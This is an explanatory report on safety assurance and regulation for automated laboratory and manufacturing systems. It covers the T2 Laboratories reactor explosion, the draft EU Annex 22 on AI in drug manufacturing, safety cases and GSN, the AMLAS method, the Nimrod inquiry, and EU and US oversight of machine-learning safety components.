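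A company cannot directly observe the rate of rare, severe accidents, so it needs evidence about each step that leads to one. If the tank's cooling fails once in five years and the cut-off fails 0.44% of the time, both fail together about once in 1,100 years. Maintenance records and proof tests can support the first two numbers, but multiplying them is valid only if nothing disables the cooling and the cut-off together. Calorimeter tests show what the reaction would do without cooling, and deliberately introduced faults show whether the safeguards respond.

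### T2 Laboratories

T2 Laboratories made a petrol additive called MCMT in Jacksonville, Florida. On 19 December 2007, its reactor exploded during the 175th batch. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) reports that the explosion killed four employees and injured 32 people, 28 of them at neighbouring businesses.

One of T2's two owners, a chemist, had developed the process with about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor. The batches needed no cooling and never got hotter than 193 °C. The Board later found that a second, far more violent reaction, between the sodium metal and the solvent, begins above about 199 °C, about six degrees hotter than any of the tests had reached.

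The production reactor held about 9,300 litres. In January 2004, Batch 1 heated up unexpectedly, and T2 added cooling to that step. The reaction ran away in Batch 5, and Batch 10 also got hotter than expected. T2 changed the recipe with each of the first ten batches and never repeated a recipe to isolate the cause of the overheating. After Batch 11, the other owner, a chemical engineer, told investors that start-up had succeeded.

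In July 2005, at Batch 42, T2 increased the batch size by a third. The Board found no record of any analysis of this change, even though the larger batch could release more energy and probably needed different cooling and pressure relief. One of T2's design consultants had identified the need for a hazard and operability study, but the Board found no evidence that T2 did one.

Cooling water came from the city supply, and a single blocked pipe or faulty valve could stop it. T2 had no backup ready for use and repaired parts only after they failed. The reactor's cooling drain valve had failed during operation at least once. Earlier operating procedures included instructions for a loss of cooling, but the version in use in 2007 did not.

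At 1:23 p.m. on the day of the explosion, the operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. The reactor burst ten minutes later. Its rupture disc, meant to relieve excess pressure, was set at 400 pounds per square inch, and T2 had sized it for the gas produced in normal operation. Once the second reaction had begun, a disc with that setting probably could not have saved the reactor, whatever its size. A disc set at 75 pounds would probably have opened during the first reaction and let the mixture cool by boiling.

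T2 had completed 133 batches at the larger size. Even if the batches were independent and similar, that record would be compatible with an explosion rate as high as 2.2% per batch. At T2's final pace of three batches a week, that rate would mean an average of one explosion every 15 weeks.

A longer record would have been little better evidence. Each successful batch showed that the cooling had worked well enough that day, but not what the reaction would do without it. The laboratory tests that the Board commissioned did show this, and the second reaction burst the test cells. The successes may also have encouraged false confidence, since employees expected the owner with the engineering degree to control any upset. The fire destroyed the records of later batches, so nobody can know how many warnings they contained.

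US process safety rules require hazard analysis and change control at many chemical plants, but they did not cover this step of T2's process because T2 used none of the listed chemicals and the mixture did not meet the legal definition of a flammable liquid. Proper change control would have required someone to work out, before Batch 42, what would happen to a batch of that size if the cooling water stopped.

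### Annex 22 and models that keep learning

T2 changed its process without enough review. A company can also review changes so slowly that it keeps using a worse system than it needs to. European regulators have to weigh both risks when AI is used in drug manufacturing.

Annex 22 is still a draft, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting of European medicines regulators, give early 2027 for its publication. It would apply to AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S limits it to static models, whose parameters stay fixed during use, and to models that always give the same output for the same input. Generative AI, large language models and models that keep learning during use "should not be used in critical GMP applications" (GMP is good manufacturing practice). In less critical uses, qualified people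 would be responsible for checking that generative AI's output is suitable.

If the reactor cell's production tank made a medicine, a language model could not choose its doses under this draft. The laboratory cell could still use a language model for early research, which the annex does not cover.

The exclusions may not remain in the final annex. At a meeting in February 2026, industry representatives asked EMA to allow generative AI in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework. For a workshop that began on 30 June, the agency asked experts how the annex could accommodate adaptive models and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*). *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) points out that language models would have difficulty satisfying much of the draft even without a ban. For example,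 a company can't prove that its test data are independent of the training data if it doesn't know what the training data were.

The draft's caution about continual learning has a good statistical basis. If the reactor cell's planner updates itself every morning, no version ever completes more than 12 runs, and 12 clean runs are compatible with an incident rate of up to 22%. Evidence from earlier versions helps only if the team can show that the update changed nothing important. A model that keeps updating can also learn from a faulty sensor, and nobody will have tested the resulting version.

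But freezing a model also delays improvements. Suppose a camera model inspects a million glass vials in six months, 1,000 of them cracked, and misses 4% of the cracked ones. A retrained version would miss 2%. If approving the retrained version takes those six months, 20 more cracked vials get through than if it had been in use. The draft allows a company to replace one frozen model with another, but the company must evaluate whether each change requires a new test and justify any decision not to run one.

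A change plan approved in advance can shorten the delay. The company describes the updates it expects to make, how it will test each one, what results it will accept and how it will roll the update back. The regulator or accountable person approves the plan once, and updates that stay within it need no further approval. The US Congress authorised such plans for medical devices in 2022, and the Food and Drug Administration calls them predetermined change control plans. The draft annex has no equivalent.

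A plan for the reactor cell might let the team retrain the planner every month on the cell's own data, provided each retrained version passes the replay test and a week of shadow running. A new type of model, a new reagent or a wider temperature range would still need full review.

Such a plan can still let a planner get worse. If each month's version may score one point below the previous one, the planner could be 12 points worse after a year, so the team should compare every version with the one it originally approved. Reusing the same test is also risky. A slightly worse planner may have only a 5% chance of passing by luck, but if the team tries 12 such planners, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. The draft annex would require companies to record how many times they have used each set of test data, which would at least show when a test needs replacing.

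## The safety case and outside inspection

An inspector would want to know whether the reactor cell is safe to leave alone at night. A proof-test record, a calorimeter report and an approved change plan each cover only a narrow part of that question. A safety case combines them into an argument that settles it. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, defines an assurance case as a "compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what it should in a particular setting. A safety case is an assurance case about whether a system is acceptably safe.

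### Claims, evidence and the reasoning between them

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the feed valve closes whenever the coolant stops". Evidence is something a person or instrument recorded, such as the result of a test with water in the vessel. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. A valve that closes on water will also close on reagent, but only if the reagent leaves no deposits that hold it open. If nobody has checked for deposits, their absence is an assumption, which Witulski (2016) defines as an unsubstantiated claim.

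Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) draws these elements as a diagram, with a different shape for each.

| Element | Shape | Example from the reactor cell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | A cooling failure cannot make a vessel boil |
| Strategy (how the argument divides a claim) | Parallelogram | Consider each hazard in turn |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | The calorimeter report |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The written operating domain |
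| Assumption | Oval marked A | Every bottle reacts as fast as the tested one |
| Justification | Oval marked J | Why a five-degree margin is enough |

Solid arrowheads point from a claim to whatever supports it, and hollow ones point to its context, assumptions and justifications. A reader can follow the arrows down from the top and see at once if a claim has no evidence under it. Someone still has to read the calorimeter report to judge whether it is sound, because the diagram doesn't show that.

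### A safety case for the night runs

The top claim for the reactor cell might be that it is acceptably safe to run from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. with nobody in the building, as long as it uses 100-millilitre vessels and approved recipes. The company has to define "acceptably". For example, it might accept one vessel boiling over inside the enclosure every ten years, and one fire spreading beyond it every 10,000 years. Without such figures, reviewers who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether the cell is acceptably safe.

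Five claims support the top one.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A cooling failure cannot make an approved recipe boil | Calorimeter results and the peak-temperature calculation | An impurity halves the speed of the reaction |
| The feed stops if the coolant fails | Tests with water, and a separate mechanical thermostat | One technician miscalibrated both channels |
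| The planner cannot exceed the approved limits | Command checks refused every planted bad command | Somebody can raise a limit without approval |
| The arm cannot move while a person is inside the fence | Interlock tests and lockout records | A magnet is taped over the door switch |
| After any other fault, the cell reaches its safe state without help | Power and network cuts with water in the vessels | The stirrer's backup battery has aged and runs for only ten minutes |

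The top claim depends on all five supporting claims. If each had a 95% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all five were true would be about 77%. Nobody can measure confidence that precisely, but a safety case can be weaker than any one of its parts.

The team has to answer each doubt. If an impurity halves the reaction speed, a 33-minute dose is no longer safe. A 64-minute dose would be safe, but dosing 12 vessels one after another would take almost 13 hours, which is longer than the night. The team could instead run a small trial reaction with every new bottle and restrict the claim to bottles that pass.

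If the team can't resolve a doubt, the cell should not run at night. A company that has already bought the equipment may find that hard to accept. Spayne and colleagues expect that some naval autonomous systems will never be certified, and they ask in their early analysis whether a given job needs autonomy at all.

### Two methods from York

Claims about a learned model need a different kind of evidence, because nobody can read its rules. In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for such models, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). It has six stages, shown here for a camera model that stops the reactor cell's arm when it detects a person.

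| Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Scoping | States which hazard the model controls and what the rest of the cell does |
| Requirements | Turns "stop in time" into a testable target, such as locating a person to within 10 centimetres in under a tenth of a second |
| Data | Collects images of people standing, crouching and half hidden, in bright and dim light |
| Learning | Trains the model and records why it chose that design |
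| Verification | Tests the model on images that its developers have never seen |
| Deployment | Installs the model and checks that the camera's height, lighting and view match the data |

At each stage the team fills in a GSN template, so the safety case develops along with the model. The requirements stage is particularly useful because the team specifies which errors matter instead of relying on average accuracy. A model that finds 99% of people but usually misses someone crouching behind a rack would fail the requirements.

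A second York method, SACE, published in 2022, covers the whole autonomous system. Its users start with the operating context and look for situations in which a decision could be dangerous even though no part has failed. They also provide evidence about what the system does after leaving its operating domain. In the reactor cell's safety case, the four-minute dose would be listed as a hazardous decision, and the camera's blind spots would be covered in the AMLAS part.

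Published examples come mainly from transport, space and health care. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg and colleagues, 2023) applies AMLAS to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians, and the complete safety case is published with the code and data. The brake was tested only in a simulator, so the safety claim applies only to the simulator. York researchers have also used AMLAS for a satellite system that detects wildfires. These projects are good evidence that a team can follow the method from start to finish, but they provide no accident data, and neither involved robots handling chemicals.

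### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry. *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that leaking or overflowing fuel had probably reached a hot-air pipe. Design changes made decades earlier had put the fuel and the pipe close together.

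BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared most of the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* reports that the safety case took four years. About 40% of the hazards were still open when BAE Systems handed the work over. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's description of the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish". The inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

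The people involved treated the Nimrod's safety case as paperwork because they assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years, according to the summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Staff at a laboratory that has run overnight hundreds of times without incident could easily make the same mistake.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks even competent safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe instead. In US Senate testimony the same year, which appears in the MIT Energy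 Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry*, Leveson used the Nimrod as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments and have little time left to make anything safer.

### Can a safety case be more than paperwork?

Supporters of safety cases accept much of this and have changed the method. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added a notation for counter-arguments, which SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists under "dialectic". In the reactor cell's diagram, the taped magnet would get a box attached to the claim about the arm, which would stay there until somebody answered the objection. The company could also pay a second team to find doubts and judge that team by how many serious ones it finds. Both measures only help with doubts that somebody thinks of. A hazard and operability study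 gives the second team a systematic place to start.

Independent assessors are another remedy, but they add little if they read only the summary. The Nimrod inquiry found that QinetiQ, the defence company hired as independent adviser, had supported the safety case without properly checking BAE Systems' reports. The reactor cell's assessor should choose which tests to repeat, have access to the raw logs and receive the same fee whatever the verdict.

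Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter. The inquiry recommended renaming them "risk cases" and, where possible, having the people who run the equipment write them instead of consultants. A chemist who works on the reactor cell is more likely than a consultant to know about the magnet. In *Zen and Safety Cases*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that building a safety case could be tedious or rewarding, depending on attitude.

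A safety case also has to change with the equipment. For each claim, the team can name a measurement that would show the claim was wrong. The claim about boiling depends on how much reagent is left unreacted, so if the cell's heat measurements indicate more than 31%, the software should stop night runs until someone has reviewed the claim. The claim about the planner needs review with each new version of the planner. A company that budgets only for writing the safety case, and not for updating it, will soon have an inaccurate one.

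### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Leveson found that most publications on them explained how to prepare one or gave opinions, and did not test whether they worked.

The usual example in favour of safety cases is North Sea oil. The Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and from 1992 Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. No British platform has had a disaster on that scale since. But operators also fitted emergency valves to pipelines, and responsibility for offshore safety passed from the energy ministry to HSE, the workplace regulator. Any of these changes could have helped.

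A direct comparison would need very many plants. Suppose a serious accident happens once in 1,000 years of operation at a typical plant, and a safety case halves that rate. Over ten years, 500 plants without safety cases would have five accidents on average, and 500 plants with them would have 2.5. There is about a 23% chance that the plants with safety cases would have at least as many accidents as the others, so a study this size could easily miss a real benefit.

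Researchers could test whether safety cases reveal faults by giving several teams the design of a reactor cell with ten planted flaws. Half the teams would write a safety case, the other half would spend the same time on hazard analysis and testing, and the researchers would count the flaws each group found. Until someone runs this experiment, the best reason to write a safety case is that it exposes gaps that are easy to miss in scattered documents. Writing one should not take money from testing or from physical safeguards such as a slow pump or a valve.

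### Who checks from outside?

Several kinds of outsider may examine an automated facility. Certification bodies assess a product's design, usually before sale and for a fee from the manufacturer. Medicines inspectors visit drug plants and read original records, as they did at Able Laboratories, and can keep a product off the market. Workplace regulators look for dangers to staff, often after a complaint or an injury. Accident investigators come after harm has occurred. One of them, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, can recommend changes but can't fine anyone or order a plant to close.

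In *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues propose independent audits of highly automated systems. The auditors would check that a company had assessed the risks beforehand, kept an audit trail and followed local rules. Falco and colleagues take financial auditing as their model, with rules that an auditor can mark as met or not met. They also want companies to share anonymised data on accidents and near misses. They point out that investigators need witnesses and physical evidence, as well as a recorder, to explain an accident.

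Yes-or-no rules suit some questions about the reactor cell. An auditor can easily establish whether a technician tested the coolant cut-off in the past year. A yes-or-no rule can't settle whether the team's model of a new reaction is right, and an auditor without a chemist might pass a cell with perfect paperwork and a dangerous recipe. Another weakness of financial auditing is that the audited company pays the auditor. Falco and colleagues name Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, as an exception to the trust people place in audited accounts.

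Coverage differs greatly between types of facility.

| | Factory | Drug plant | Research laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before start-up | The machine's maker declares that it meets the rules, and outsiders check a few types | The same, plus a licence to make medicines | Often only the institution's own safety staff |
| During operation | Workplace inspectors, at irregular intervals | Medicines inspectors return regularly, and workplace inspectors may also visit | Workplace inspectors occasionally, and biosafety committees for some biology |
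| Main concern | Injuries | Quality of the medicine and its records | Chemical and biological hazards |
| What outsiders may miss | Recipes that the planner writes after start-up | A recipe that makes good medicine but could overheat the tank | Custom combinations of equipment |

Large chemical sites face stricter checks. Under European rules, sites that hold enough dangerous material must give the authorities a safety report, which resembles a safety case. For most flammable liquids, even the lowest tier of those rules starts at 5,000 tonnes. The reactor cell's production tank holds about one tonne, so the company would probably not have to write a safety case unless a customer or insurer asked for one.

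### The EU's Machinery Regulation

Manufacturers can judge for themselves whether most machines meet European safety law (Baker McKenzie, 2025). For six categories, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027, requires an assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national government has approved to assess products. Two of these categories cover safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. For a complete machine, the notified body has to assess only the learned safety system. The Irish standards authority, NSAI, notes that manufacturers need this assessment even if they follow an official European standard.

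The maker of an ordinary light curtain for the reactor cell could assess its own product if it followed the relevant European standards. The maker of a camera system that does the same job using machine learning might need a notified body to assess it. The planner would not need that assessment because it chooses recipes and performs no safety function, even though it has far more influence than either device over what happens in the vessel.

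The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a certification company, argues that most trained models qualify, including those that no longer learn after installation, because their behaviour evolved during training. Intertek would gain customers from this reading. The regulation's wording gives some support to a narrower reading that excludes these frozen models. It requires manufacturers to consider hazards that could arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen model's behaviour doesn't evolve after installation. But the narrower reading would let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by freezing a poor model, and a frozen model's failures are just as hard to predict. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a cautious manufacturer would go to a notified body.

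Some of the other requirements resemble an operating domain. A self-evolving machine with some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change a safety function's settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Some laboratories may fall outside all of these rules, because the law exempts machinery built specially for temporary research use. The exemption probably covers a rig that a student assembles for a three-month project, but probably not a reactor cell that runs every night for years. A company that builds machinery for its own use counts as a manufacturer, and the law treats several machines that work together as a single machine. The company that assembled the cell would therefore have to assess the whole cell, even if every part it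 bought came with a certificate.

### The Digital Omnibus

Until 2026, learned safety components in machinery were also due to come under the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, was signed on 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. It moved machinery to a part of the Act's product list where the detailed high-risk rules don't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a law it writes under powers from the Parliament and member states. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. According to a summary by Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), they must reflect risk management, data governance, quality management and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things.

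Industry's main argument was that two overlapping laws cost money without making machines safer. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need one assessment for an AI safety component and another for the machine that contains it. *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025), a joint industry paper, also warned that companies and authorities might interpret the new machinery requirements differently. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) warned that companies could have to comply with cybersecurity rules twice because two laws had different dates. The Omnibus left the Machinery Regulation's January 2027 start unchanged.

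Ståhl and Romani reply for the trade unions that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. The Omnibus's preamble supports this, since it lists provisions that let manufacturers include AI risks in their existing risk and quality systems. Ståhl and Romani also object to the wait until August 2028, during which workers will lack AI-specific protections such as rules on training data.

The general duty to make machines safe continues during the wait, and notified bodies will still assess self-evolving safety components from January 2027. The Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets its deadline, machinery will get its AI rules no later than those products do, though a year later than the original AI Act had planned.

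The unions' argument about a delay by the Commission is stronger, because the rules for lifts will apply automatically on that date, while the rules for machinery won't exist until the Commission writes them. Europe's record on AI deadlines is poor. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the AI Act's harmonised standards, on quality management. In the meantime, the European Union lets machinery manufacturers use the AI Act's standards to show that they meet the corresponding safety requirements, but with only one standard available, this doesn't yet help much. Ståhl and Romani also point out that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one.

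They also worry about the definition of a safety component. The Omnibus's preamble excludes AI that only optimises performance or automates work, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. A planner that could cause a fire might therefore meet the definition, while its maker cites the preamble and calls it an optimiser. Independent safeguards would strengthen the maker's case, because a bad recipe endangers nobody if the slow pump and the cut-off make it harmless.

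### Practice in the United States

The United States has no general requirement for an outside body to assess a robot or a learned safety component before sale. Employers are mainly responsible for safety, and must guard machines, enforce lockout and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. The American version of the industrial robot standard is voluntary, though inspectors and courts may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Manufacturers may also face lawsuits from injured workers.

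This approach gives companies more freedom to try new designs and avoids the delays that worry European industry. But a bad design may get no outside inspection until after an accident. European assessment can find the fault earlier, although it concentrates on the product as sold. Accident figures can't show which approach is safer, because countries define and record robot injuries differently.

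Inspectors' powers after start-up also differ. A British inspector can order dangerous work to stop immediately. An inspector from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can ask an employer to stop, but the agency needs a court order to make the employer comply. American medicines inspection is much closer to the European kind. Inspectors visit plants and demand original data.

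US regulators use safety cases in some areas. The Food and Drug Administration has recommended them since 2014 for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream. UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles and calls for companies to update it with data from the road. A self-driving laboratory could adopt much of the standard's approach.

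University laboratories have some of the weakest outside oversight. Federal OSHA doesn't cover state government employees, including those at public universities, and some states have no programme of their own for them. In January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers when an energetic compound detonated. The group had communicated its 100-milligram limit for such compounds only by word of mouth, and the students had made about 10 grams. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the university had no system for checking such limits, and that OSHA's laboratory rules dealt mainly with exposure to toxic chemicals, not explosions. In a state without its own programme, a public university could run a reactor cell every night without a workplace inspector ever seeing it, unless a funder or insurer insisted on a visit.
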